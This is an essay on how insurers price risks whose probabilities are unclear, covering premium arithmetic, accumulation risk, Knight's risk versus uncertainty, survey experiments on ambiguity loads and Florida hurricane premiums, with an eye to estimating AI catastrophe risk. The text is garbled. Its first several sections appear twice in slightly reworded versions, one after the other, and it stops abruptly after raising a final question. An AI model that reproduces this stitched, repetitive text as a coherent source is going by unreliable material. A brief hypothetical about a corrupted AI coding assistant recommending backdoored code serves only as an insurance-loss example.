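# How insurers price ambiguous new risks, and what this suggests for estimates of AI catastrophe

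## What does an insurer need to know before it can quote a price?

An insurance customer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay if a named misfortune happens within a set period, usually a year. The underwriter decides whether the insurer takes on a risk and at what price. For house fires and car crashes, the underwriter has decades of claims to work from. But there is almost no record for some events, such as a software failure that disables thousands of firms on one day or a new kind of terrorist attack. Customers still ask for quotes on these risks, and the underwriter has to name a price or decline.

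Governments, companies and researchers similarly ask people who forecast the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) how likely it is to cause a disaster on a scale nobody has seen. Underwriters have dealt with this kind of question for much longer, with their employers' money at stake. They add a margin to the price, rely on experts and scenarios, cap what they will pay, and sometimes leave the worst losses to the state. Whether any of these practices would improve an AI forecast depends on the purpose each one serves. To explain those purposes, this section starts with an ordinary premium.

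### The parts of a premium

If a house has a 1 percent chance each year of suffering $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year. If several outcomes are possible, the underwriter does this for each and adds up the results. An insurer that charged exactly $1,000 would cover its claims on average, but not administration, marketing, the assessment of losses, or the cost of the capital that regulators and rating agencies require it to hold. In an experiment reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked professional insurers for the "pure premium" on a house like this one, which is the price of the claims alone.

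Expenses are easy to add. Suppose they come to $250 for this house. Capital is harder, because the amount depends on what else the insurer covers.

An insurer that covers one house pays nothing in most years and $100,000 in a bad one. If it covers 1,000 such houses that burn independently of each other, it expects ten claims a year, or $1 million, and the yearly total is usually within about a third of that figure. Pooling the houses this way cuts the standard deviation of the average cost per house from about $9,950 to about $315. The economist Frank Knight illustrated pooling with champagne in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He explained that a nearly constant share of the bottles bursts, so the maker treats breakage as a fixed cost, like labor.

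Even a pool of 1,000 houses has bad years. In about one year in twenty there will be more than 15 claims, and the money for the extra ones has to come from somewhere. How much the insurer keeps in reserve follows from a survival constraint, a rule that it hold enough capital to keep its yearly chance of ruin below a set level. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, define the required holding as the smallest amount Z for which

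P(losses > Z) ≤ θ,

where θ is the chance of ruin that the managers or the regulator will tolerate. The European Union's Solvency II directive sets θ at 0.5 percent over one year, or 1 in 200. For the 1,000 houses, the chance of more than 18 claims is about 0.7 percent and the chance of more than 19 is about 0.3 percent. The insurer therefore needs funds for 19 claims, $1.9 million. Pure premiums bring in $1 million of this, and the owners must put up the remaining $900,000, or $900 per house. If they could earn 10 percent on that money elsewhere, each house has to earn them $90. The premium is then

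$1,000 (expected loss) + $250 (expenses) + $90 (cost of capital) = $1,340.

The $90 is also the insurer's expected profit. Competition limits that profit to what the insurer's capital could earn in another use, though an insurer with few rivals may aim higher. Walker and Dietz call this part of the price the risk load, which pays the insurer for the variability of losses when the probabilities are known. In their model, the risk load exists only because of the survival constraint. Without that constraint, the competitive price would be the expected loss plus expenses.

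### When the losses come together

If the threat is a flood that damages all 1,000 houses at once, instead of separate fires, each house still has a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is the same. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Since 1 percent is more than the tolerated 0.5 percent, the insurer must be able to pay the whole $100 million. The owners' share comes to $99,000 per house, which at 10 percent costs $9,900 a year. The premium rises to $11,150, more than eight times the price of the fire policy. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event will trigger claims on many policies at once. Real floods and hurricanes fall between these two extremes.

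An exceedance curve makes the difference visible. For each size of loss, it gives the yearly probability that losses will exceed it. These are some points on the curves for the two examples:

| Yearly losses above | 1,000 independent fire risks | One flood that hits all 1,000 houses |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | almost 100% | 1% |
| $1 million | 42% | 1% |
| $1.5 million | 5% | 1% |
| $1.9 million | 0.3% | 1% |
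| $50 million | practically 0% | 1% |
| $100 million | 0% | 0% |

An underwriter can start from a loss and read its probability off the curve, or start from a tolerated probability and read off the capital needed. The area under the curve is the expected loss, which is $1 million in both columns. Insurers get such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes from catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters.

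The survival constraint uses only one point on the curve. If the flood had a yearly chance of 0.4 percent, the insurer could meet the 1-in-200 rule without holding any capital against it, even though the flood would still ruin the company. The constraint alone does not protect against a very rare disaster, so the underwriter needs some other limit.

An insurer can also share the cost of a flood by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer that covers floods in one country and earthquakes in another is also pooling risks, because the two seldom strike in the same year. A common form of reinsurance is the quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed fraction of both premiums and losses. Gen Re, itself a reinsurer, wrote in August 2026 that many quota shares for cyber insurance cap the reinsurer's losses at around 300 percent of the premium it receives, and that the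 cap is rarely above 400 percent. The original insurer bears any losses beyond the cap. Pooling across regions also doesn't help with an event that hits every region at once.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The arithmetic so far started from a given probability of 1 percent. Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at such a figure. The first is calculation, which works for a fair die. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn, but an insurer can use the second method and count how many similar buildings burned in the past. The third is a bare estimate, made when there is no sound way to group the event with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, where too few past cases are similar enough for a table of them to be much use. Knight used "risk" for odds that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Later work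 on insurance mostly uses the term "ambiguity", meaning uncertainty about the probability itself.

Gen Re takes Knight's point to be that an insurer can price risk but not uncertainty, and illustrates it with a hypothetical cyber insurer. The company has 10,000 policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 2 percent of its customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so it expects $50 million in annual claims and can price them. Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone corrupts the underlying model so that it recommends code containing a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event. In Gen Re's view, the underwriter has no expected loss for it, only a maximum of $8 billion (4,000 × $2 million).

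Knight was less strict than this. He knew that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, sold cover against the postponement of a coronation, at rates he called almost pure guesswork. He thought that if the guesses were competent and conservative, the premiums would still cover the losses, because errors on one venture would offset errors on another. He grouped the ventures together because someone had exercised judgment on each of them. He offered no figures for this, and it can only work if there are many ventures and none is big enough to bankrupt the insurer. Coronation policies probably meet that condition, but Gen Re's example, with a possible loss of $8 billion against $150 million in premiums, does not. I think the size of that loss makes the risk hard to insure at least as much as the missing probability does.

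## What does an insurer need to know before it can quote a price?

An insurance customer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay if a named misfortune happens within a set period, usually a year. An underwriter decides whether the insurer takes on a risk and at what price. Underwriters have decades of claims to work from for house fires and car crashes, but almost no record for some other events, such as a software failure that disables thousands of firms on one day or a new kind of terrorist attack. Customers still ask for quotes on these risks, and the underwriter has to name a price or decline.

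Governments, companies and researchers similarly ask forecasters how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a disaster on a scale nobody has seen. Underwriters have been estimating unfamiliar risks for much longer, with their employers' money at stake. They add a margin to the price, rely on experts and scenarios, cap what they will pay, and sometimes leave the worst losses to the state. Whether any of these practices would improve an AI forecast depends on what each one is for, so we start with an ordinary premium.

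### The parts of a premium

If a house has a 1 percent chance each year of suffering $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, or 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 a year. When several outcomes are possible, the underwriter does this for each and adds up the results. An insurer that charged exactly $1,000 for this house would cover its claims on average but lose money overall, because that price leaves out administration, marketing, the assessment of losses, and the cost of the capital that regulators and rating agencies require an insurer to hold. The price of the claims alone is called the "pure premium". *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which professional insurers were asked for the pure premium on a house like this one.

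Suppose expenses add $250 for this house. The amount of capital is harder to work out because it depends on what else the insurer covers.

An insurer that covers one house pays nothing in most years and $100,000 in a year when the house burns. With 1,000 such houses that burn independently of each other, it expects ten claims a year, or $1 million, and the yearly total is usually within about a third of that figure. Combining the risks in this way, called pooling, reduces the standard deviation of the cost per house from about $9,950 to about $315. The economist Frank Knight illustrated pooling with champagne in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). A nearly constant share of the bottles bursts, so the maker treats breakage as a fixed cost, like labor.

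Even a pool of 1,000 houses has bad years. In about one year in twenty there will be more than 15 claims, and the money for the extra ones has to come from somewhere. How much the insurer keeps in reserve follows from a survival constraint, a rule that it hold enough capital to keep its yearly chance of ruin below a set level. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, define the required holding as the smallest amount Z for which

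P(losses > Z) ≤ θ,

where θ is the chance of ruin that the managers or the regulator will tolerate. The European Union's Solvency II directive sets θ at 0.5 percent over one year, or 1 in 200. For the 1,000 houses, the chance of more than 18 claims is about 0.7 percent and the chance of more than 19 is about 0.3 percent. The insurer therefore needs funds for 19 claims, $1.9 million. Pure premiums bring in $1 million of this, and the owners must put up the remaining $900,000, or $900 per house. If they could earn 10 percent on that money elsewhere, each house has to earn them $90. The premium is then

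$1,000 (expected loss) + $250 (expenses) + $90 (cost of capital) = $1,340.

The $90 is also the insurer's expected profit. In a competitive market, this profit can be no more than the insurer's capital would earn elsewhere, though a company with few rivals may aim higher. Walker and Dietz call this part of the price the risk load, which compensates the insurer for the variability of losses when the probabilities are known. Without the survival constraint in their model, there would be no risk load, and the competitive price would be the expected loss plus expenses.

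### When the losses come together

Suppose the threat is instead a flood that damages all 1,000 houses whenever it comes. Each house still has a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss, so the expected loss is the same. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Because the 1 percent chance of a flood exceeds the tolerated 0.5 percent, the insurer must be able to pay the whole $100 million. The owners' share comes to $99,000 per house, which at 10 percent costs $9,900 a year, and the premium rises to $11,150. That is more than eight times the price of the fire policy, although each house faces the same odds and the same damage. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event will trigger claims on many policies at once. Real floods and hurricanes fall between these two extremes.

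An exceedance curve makes the difference visible. For each size of loss, it gives the yearly probability that losses will exceed it. These are some points on the curves for the two examples:

| Yearly losses above | 1,000 independent fire risks | One flood that hits all 1,000 houses |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | almost 100% | 1% |
| $1 million | 42% | 1% |
| $1.5 million | 5% | 1% |
| $1.9 million | 0.3% | 1% |
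| $50 million | practically 0% | 1% |
| $100 million | 0% | 0% |

An underwriter can use the curve to find the probability of a given loss, or the capital needed for a given tolerated probability. The area under the curve is the expected loss, which is $1 million in both columns. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers get these curves from catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters.

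The survival constraint uses only one point on the curve, so by itself it doesn't protect the insurer against very rare disasters. If the flood had a yearly chance of 0.4 percent, the insurer could meet the 1-in-200 rule without holding any capital against it, even though the flood would still ruin the company. The underwriter needs some other limit for such risks.

An insurer can share the risk of a flood by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer that covers floods in one country and earthquakes in another also pools risk, because the two seldom strike in the same year. Pooling across regions does not protect against an event that hits every region at once. In a common form of reinsurance, the quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed fraction of both premiums and losses. Gen Re, itself a reinsurer, wrote in August 2026 that many quota shares for cyber insurance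 cap the reinsurer's losses at around 300 percent of the premium it receives, and rarely above 400 percent. The original insurer bears any losses above the cap.

### Known odds and unknown odds

This arithmetic assumed that the 1 percent was known. Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at such a figure. The first is to calculate it, as a person can for a fair die. The second is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates the chance of a fire from how many similar buildings have burned. The third is a bare estimate, made when there is no sound way to group the event with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. Too little resembles that decision for a table of past cases to be worth much. Knight used "risk" for odds that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Later work on insurance mostly uses "ambiguity"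 for uncertainty about the probability itself.

Knight's point, as Gen Re summarizes it, is that an insurer can price risk but not uncertainty. Gen Re illustrates this with an invented cyber insurer that has 10,000 policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. About 2 percent of its customers suffer an ordinary incident each year at an average cost of $250,000, so it expects $50 million in annual claims and can price them. Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone corrupts the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event. In Gen Re's view, the underwriter has no expected loss to work with, only a maximum of $8 billion (4,000 × $2 million).

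Knight was less strict. He knew that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured businesses against a coronation not taking place on schedule, at rates that were close to guesswork. He thought that if the guesses were competent and conservative, the premiums would still cover the losses, because errors on one venture would offset errors on another. He offered no figures, and this can only work if there are many ventures and none is big enough to bankrupt the insurer. Coronation policies probably meet those conditions, but Gen Re's example, with a possible loss of $8 billion against $150 million in premiums, does not. The size of that loss is at least as much of a problem as the missing probability.

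In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of whether people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A player names a color, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it matches. Most people have no favorite color in either urn, but most would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whether they are betting on red or on black. No set of probabilities fits that pattern. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the other urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, yet the two chances must add up to one.

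Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supported them. He was struck that many people stuck to their choices after he showed them that these conflicted with the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, a set of rules for consistent choice. He explained this by saying that people also weigh how good their information is. In his account, they don't expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates.

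He also wrote out the obvious objection. A best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. His imagined chooser replies that he would back his estimate if the bet were for pennies, but that with a lot at stake and little to go on, he also wants to know how badly things could reasonably turn out. Insurers who charge for ambiguity face the same objection. The charge is called an ambiguity load, and it brings the premium to its full form:

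premium = expected loss + expenses + risk load + ambiguity load.

Walker and Dietz derive prices of this form by requiring the insurer to hold enough capital to meet the survival constraint under every estimate it takes seriously.

### A shared range or a disagreement

An underwriter can be unsure of a probability because experts agree on a range but give no single figure, or because each expert gives a different figure. Cabantous and colleagues call the first case imprecise ambiguity and the second conflict ambiguity. For the house in their experiment, two risk-modeling firms might both say that the yearly chance of damage is between 0.5 and 2 percent, or one might say 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent.

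The outer numbers are the same in both cases, and the expected loss could be anything from $500 to $2,000, but an underwriter may draw different conclusions about the experts. Cabantous and colleagues predicted that insurers would attribute a shared range to the difficulty of the question, and a disagreement to the incompetence of at least one expert. In the experiment, insurers charged on average 25 to 30 percent more for a one-year contract under ambiguity than when the experts agreed on 1 percent.

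Even without any extra charge, the underwriter has to choose how to combine the experts' estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, which gives an expected loss of $1,250. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 percent, which gives $1,000. The first figure is a quarter higher than the second, and the gap grows quickly as the estimates move further apart.

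### When a risk is insurable

Insurers have checklists for deciding whether a risk is insurable. A standard one, which Baruch Berliner published in 1982, has nine criteria covering the losses, the market and the law. Four conditions matter most here. The insurer must be able to estimate the probability of a loss and afford the largest possible one. Losses must not all happen at once, and moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, must stay within limits.

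Few risks meet these conditions perfectly. Fire insurance is long established, yet Knight pointed out that fires spread between buildings, and that moral hazard was one reason insurers covered only the direct damage, or part of it. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, applied Berliner's list to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It found problems with all four conditions: little loss data, potentially very large losses, failures that can spread quickly across many customers, and safety practices that an insurer may struggle to verify. It called its ratings inherently subjective, and it expects claims to become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

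That hope applies to everyday failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a copyright claim. An AI catastrophe estimate is a probability that AI will cause a rare and severe harm, with deaths or damage above a stated threshold, usually by a stated date. Such a harm fits all four conditions poorly: there is no record of past losses, the damage could exceed what any insurer or government can pay, it could strike everywhere at once, and its probability depends partly on how careful AI developers are.

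## How much more do insurers charge when the probability is unclear?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers describe a hypothetical risk to insurance professionals, give some a precise probability and others an uncertain one, and compare the prices they quote. Real policies rarely allow this comparison, because risks whose odds are well known usually differ in other ways from risks whose odds are not. But respondents in these experiments lose nothing by quoting a price that is too high or too low.

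### A warranty on a computer part

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, surveyed actuaries, who calculate premiums for underwriters. They mailed questionnaires to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America and received 469 answers for this study. The respondents averaged almost 14 years of experience.

Each actuary advised an imaginary manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty for a part in a new personal computer. A repair would cost $100, and the part could fail only once. Some actuaries read that experts had tested the part, agreed on the chance of a breakdown and were confident in it. Others read that the test results had confused the experts, who disagreed, and that the actuary should not trust the estimate much. The questionnaire gave both groups the same probability, describing it to the second group as their best estimate.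 An actuary who looked only at expected loss would have named the same price in both cases.

Hogarth and Kunreuther also varied the chance of a breakdown, the number of computers sold, and whether the parts failed independently. In the alternative, a manufacturing flaw meant that if one part failed, all of them would. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, give the median answers for a sale of 100,000 computers. Expressed as multiples of the expected loss, the prices were:

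| Chance of a breakdown | Independent, clear odds | Independent, unclear odds | All fail together, clear odds | All fail together, unclear odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.05 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

If the chance of a breakdown is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 per computer. For computers that would all fail together, the median actuary charged about $1.22 when the probability was clear and about $11 when it was unclear. A price of $11 would equal the expected loss only if the chance of a breakdown were 11 percent. Each figure in the table comes from 14 to 22 actuaries, so the multiples are rough.

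The effect is smaller when averaged over the whole sample. Hogarth and Kunreuther divided the expected loss by each quoted price, so a lower ratio means a more expensive warranty. For independent breakdowns, the average ratio was 0.85 with clear odds and 0.56 with unclear odds, or prices of about 1.2 and 1.8 times the expected loss. When all the computers would fail together, the ratios were 0.60 and 0.36, or about 1.7 and 2.8 times. Unclear odds alone therefore raised the price about as much as the risk of simultaneous failure alone.

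The actuaries charged considerably more for an unclear probability even when either all the parts would fail or none would. This case is the cleaner test of whether they charge for the ambiguity itself, because under the standard theory of risk aversion only the best estimate of the probability should affect the price. When parts fail independently, doubt about the failure rate also makes the total number of claims somewhat harder to predict, which gives an insurer that dislikes variable losses a reason to charge more.

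They also added proportionately more to the price of rarer events, even when the odds were clear. In experiments that Hogarth and Kunreuther published in 1989, people, including some actuaries, priced insurance as buyers and as sellers. Both sides disliked unclear odds when a loss was unlikely. The dislike faded as the loss became more likely, and buyers facing a probable loss preferred unclear odds.

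Six actuaries in the warranty survey refused to insure at any price. All six had received unclear odds, and five of them were considering a simultaneous failure. The average prices exclude these refusals, so they slightly understate the reaction to unclear odds.

### How the actuaries reached their prices

Eighty-nine actuaries wrote comments on their questionnaires, and 70 explained their reasoning. All 70 used the expected loss. Twenty quoted it as the price, and 30 named a higher price without explaining the difference. Another 15 stated an adjustment, usually a multiplier. The remaining five added an amount based on the standard deviation of the losses.

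The multipliers look like rules of thumb. For an unclear 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100, one actuary calculated an expected loss of 10 cents, wrote that they wanted a "20% hedge", and charged 12 cents. For an unclear 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, another actuary multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. At a 65 percent chance, the same actuary multiplied by only 100/80. A third actuary charged $35,000 for a clear 35 percent chance of losing $100,000. When the chance was unclear, this actuary applied a "conf factor" of 1.25, presumably for "confidence", and charged $43,750.

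None of these notes explains where the multiplier came from, and the profession's literature was not much help. One formula that actuaries used at the time was

premium = (1 + α) × expected loss,

where α stands for the doubt about the estimate and random variation in losses. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no discussion of how to set α.

Several respondents complained that the questionnaire did not state how much the company could afford to lose. In a group interview, actuaries at a large insurer likewise told Hogarth and Kunreuther that they first look at the largest possible loss and what it would do to the insurer's other business, and set a price only if the risk is acceptable. Another actuary, commenting on an unclear 1-in-10 chance that every computer would fail, said he would either refuse to insure it or charge almost the full amount of the possible claim.

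### Underwriters and reinsurers

An actuary recommends a price, but the underwriter decides what to charge. Kunreuther and colleagues sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and got 171 back from 43 of the companies, a response rate of 19 percent. They published the full study with Mark Spranca in 1995.

The underwriters priced a loss of about $1 million with a yearly chance of about 1 percent, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions, the experts disagreed widely about the probability. In others, the loss could be anywhere from nothing to $2 million, with $1 million as the best estimate. The peril was either unnamed, an earthquake that damages a factory, or a leak from an underground tank of toxic chemicals. These are the approximate premiums that the average answers imply:

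| Peril | Everything clear | Probability unclear | Size of loss unclear | Both unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

An unclear probability alone raised the premium by about 54 percent for the unnamed peril and the tank, but by only 19 percent for the earthquake. Perhaps underwriters already distrust earthquake probabilities and don't fully believe it when they read in a questionnaire that the experts agree. The earthquake had the highest premium of the three perils when everything was supposedly clear, which fits that explanation. But each row comes from only 23 to 32 people, so the difference may be noise.

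Kunreuther and colleagues also wrote to 1,390 underwriters in reinsurance and other specialist insurance. Only 123, or 9 percent, sent usable answers, so they may not be typical. For a loss with a 1-in-200 chance, uncertainty about the odds raised the implied price by about 26 percent for an earthquake, 50 percent for an unnamed peril and 69 percent for a defective batch of products.

Kunreuther and colleagues therefore also interviewed reinsurance underwriters, whose answers depended on the kind of uncertainty. The underwriters said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, but might charge more. They tended to refuse cover at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or that the information was unreliable.

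An insurance price can include more than one increase for the same uncertainty. The actuary may raise the recommended price before the underwriter adds a margin, and the reinsurer's price may include a third increase. If each adds 25 percent, the price almost doubles, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that actuaries and underwriters disclose their adjustments, but did not measure how often this duplication happens.

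### When the experts disagree

The experts in these surveys were unsure and also disagreed with each other. Laure Cabantous and colleagues tested the two conditions separately in their experiment on house insurance. Her earlier survey of French actuaries, published in 2007, suggested that they disliked disagreement among experts more than a range the experts agreed on.

For the later experiment, trade associations told their members about an online questionnaire in 2008, and 80 people at US insurers completed it. About two thirds were actuaries and only three were underwriters. More than three quarters had five years of experience or less. Each respondent priced a fire, a flood and a hurricane risk for an insurer with 1,000 homes. The information about probability was different for each risk: a firm 1 percent, the shared range, or the two conflicting figures.

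These were the premiums per home for a one-year contract. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high quotes.

| | Both firms estimate 1% | Both give a range of 0.5–2% | One estimates 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, average | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood, average | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane, average | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards, average | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
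| All hazards, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

On average, respondents charged 25 percent more when the probability was given as a range than when it was a firm 1 percent, and 30 percent more when there was disagreement about it. Chance is very unlikely to explain either gap. But only 41 of the 80 respondents charged more in both ambiguous cases, and 16 charged more in one of them.

The evidence that insurers charge more for disagreement than for a range is much weaker. Across all hazards, respondents charged 4.5 percent more for disagreement, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.45, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference). For floods and hurricanes, they charged 8.5 and 13.9 percent more, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fires, they charged 8.3 percent less, which was just significant (p = 0.049). Respondents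 also priced a 20-year contract, for which the fire discount was 29.4 percent (p = 0.013). But Cabantous and colleagues made six such comparisons, covering three hazards at two contract lengths. A standard correction for six tests requires a p below about 0.008, and neither fire result meets it.

For fires, many respondents blamed disagreement between the modeling firms on incompetence, as Cabantous and colleagues had predicted. All 26 people who saw two matching fire estimates considered both firms competent, compared with 79 percent of those who saw a range and 60 percent of those who saw a disagreement. The share who thought at least one firm had done its work badly rose from 15 percent when the firms agreed to 44 percent when they disagreed. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement had no statistically significant effect on these judgments.

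Respondents also often blamed the difficulty of the task. When the firms agreed on 1 percent for a flood, only 8 percent of respondents thought the estimate was very difficult to make. This rose to 85 percent when the firms gave a range, and to 100 percent when they disagreed. For hurricanes, most respondents thought the task was difficult whatever the firms said, and about half found it unusual that two firms would agree on exactly 1 percent. Cabantous and colleagues attributed this to the variety of climate models and assumptions used to estimate hurricane risk.

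Fire was the only hazard for which respondents charged less for disagreement than for a range, even though disagreement damaged the firms' reputations most for fire. This suggests that distrust of the experts was not what raised prices.

### How much of the 25 percent is an ambiguity load?

The warranty and underwriter surveys gave respondents the same best estimate whether the odds were clear or unclear. In the study by Cabantous and colleagues, respondents had to combine 0.5 and 2 percent into a single estimate themselves when the odds were unclear. The researchers chose 1 percent for the clear case because it is the geometric mean of the two. But an insurer that uses the arithmetic mean starts from an expected loss of $1,250, so it would charge 25 percent more than in the clear case even if it did not dislike ambiguity.

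That is as large as the average surcharge for a range. The average premium for a firm probability of 1 percent was $1,281, or 1.28 times the expected loss of $1,000. The average premium for a range was $1,596, which is also 1.28 times the expected loss if that loss is $1,250. On this reading, there is no surcharge for a range, and the surcharge for disagreement falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent, because its premium was 1.33 times $1,250.

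Because some respondents might have averaged this way, Cabantous and colleagues ran a second test, in which they subtracted the expected loss from each premium and compared the remaining margins. In their accepted manuscript, they subtracted $1,125 in the ambiguous cases instead of $1,250, the average they describe, which made the margins under ambiguity look $125 too large. The published article uses $1,250, and its results are weaker. For one-year contracts, the margins under ambiguity are still significantly higher, but p rises from 0.001 to 0.032 for a range and 0.038 for disagreement. For 20-year contracts, both differences were significant in the manuscript, but neither is in the published article.

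Even the one-year result may be partly due to comparing margins in dollars. After the correction, the average margin is $632 with a firm probability, $857 with a range and $823 with a disagreement. But the expected loss is $1,000 in the first case and $1,250 in the other two, so an insurer that always adds the same percentage would also add more dollars in those two. As multiples of the expected loss, the arithmetic averages of the premiums are nearly the same, at 1.63, 1.69 and 1.66.

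The medians show a clearer markup for ambiguity. When the probability was a firm 1 percent, the median premium was $1,000, exactly the expected loss. It was $1,500 when the probability was given as a range and $1,925 when there was disagreement about it, which are 20 and 54 percent above $1,250. A typical respondent may have added a sizable margin only when the probability was unclear. However, Cabantous and colleagues report no significance test for the medians.

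Respondents probably didn't all use the same rule. When the hurricane's probability was given as a range, the median premium was $1,250, which is what arithmetic averaging gives. When firms disagreed about the flood's probability, the median was $2,000, the expected loss if the more pessimistic firm is right. The 25 percent average probably mixes several rules, so I would not use it as a measure of the ambiguity load. The older surveys are better evidence that a load exists, because they held the best estimate constant. Even in those surveys, respondents who read that the experts were confused may have privately raised the probability.

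### Hurricane premiums in Florida

Prices from real contracts are harder to find. Hogarth and Kunreuther mention a television manufacturer that promised to pay for sets its customers had bought if Belgium won the 1986 soccer World Cup. The manufacturer paid about $30,000 to insure against a $300,000 loss. Bookmakers gave Belgium odds of 25 to 1, which implies an expected loss of about $11,500, so the premium was roughly 2.6 times that. But we can't tell from a single price how much of the margin was for ambiguity and how much was for expenses, profit and ordinary risk.

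Florida has data on thousands of policies and a direct measure of how much experts disagree. Insurers there must base their rate requests on hurricane models that a state commission has approved, and the commission publishes each model's loss forecasts by ZIP code. In *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, Heitfield (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, compared the forecasts of seven approved models with homeowners' premiums in 2019 and 2021.

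All seven models start from the same record of Atlantic storms, which goes back to the 1850s. Their forecasts differ mainly because the modelers make different assumptions about how storms behave and how much damage they do. For each ZIP code, Heitfield measured dispersion as the standard deviation of the seven forecasts divided by their mean. In 2021, this ratio averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. For a $300,000 house in a typical ZIP code, the seven forecasts average roughly $1,300 in hurricane losses a year, with a standard deviation of about $400.

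Heitfield then estimated an equation of the form

ln(premium) = β × ln(dispersion) + other factors + error,

where β is approximately the percentage change in the premium when dispersion rises by 1 percent. The other factors include the mean of the seven forecasts, house prices, income and population density. His data covered 560 ZIP codes with about three quarters of the state's population. Places with few insurers or policies are missing because the Treasury Department withheld their figures.

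Areas where the models disagree could also be expensive to insure for an unrelated reason, such as exposure to other hazards. Heitfield therefore separated lasting differences between ZIP codes from changes within each ZIP code between 2019 and 2021. Several modeling firms made major updates in that period, so dispersion changed while most other features of a neighborhood did not. Using only the changes within ZIP codes, he estimated β at 0.14. When he assumed that both kinds of variation have the same effect, he got 0.26. If dispersion had been 10 percent lower in 2021, the typical homeowner would have saved about $50 a year by the first estimate and $90 by the second, on a premium of roughly $3,300.

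Arithmetic averaging can't explain this result, because Heitfield held the mean forecast constant. An insurer that priced from the arithmetic mean would charge the same however far apart the forecasts were, and one that used the geometric mean would charge less as they spread out around the same arithmetic mean. Some of the effect could still be a risk load, an extra charge for variable losses, because Heitfield couldn't directly measure how variable losses were in each ZIP code and had to approximate it from the mean forecast.

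Regulation is another possible explanation. Florida limits what insurers may charge, and the limit depends partly on the loss forecasts they submit. Suppose the approved models estimate the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss at between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the regulator allows premiums up to 20 percent above the expected loss. An insurer that submits a forecast of 1 percent may charge up to $1,200, but one that submits 2 percent may charge up to $2,400. If the limit holds its price down, the insurer gains by choosing the most pessimistic approved model, even if it believes the true chance is 1 percent and does not mind ambiguity.

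Both explanations predict higher premiums where the models disagree more. Heitfield treats the limit as binding throughout Florida, so every insurer there charges the maximum whether or not it dislikes ambiguity, and we can't tell from the prices which explanation is right. Where no limit binds, his model predicts that disagreement raises prices only if insurers dislike ambiguity. He therefore suggests comparing strictly regulated states with lightly regulated ones.

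## Why would a profit-seeking insurer charge for ambiguity?

An insurer that cares only about its average profit has no obvious reason to charge more when a probability is unclear. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss at 0.5 and 2 percent, and the insurer trusts them equally. Its expected loss is $1,250, the same as if both experts had said 1.25 percent. Yet the professionals in the surveys usually charged more for unclear odds. Part of the explanation is that a large number of customers share the same uncertain probability, which gives an insurer reason to charge more even if it doesn't dislike ambiguity.

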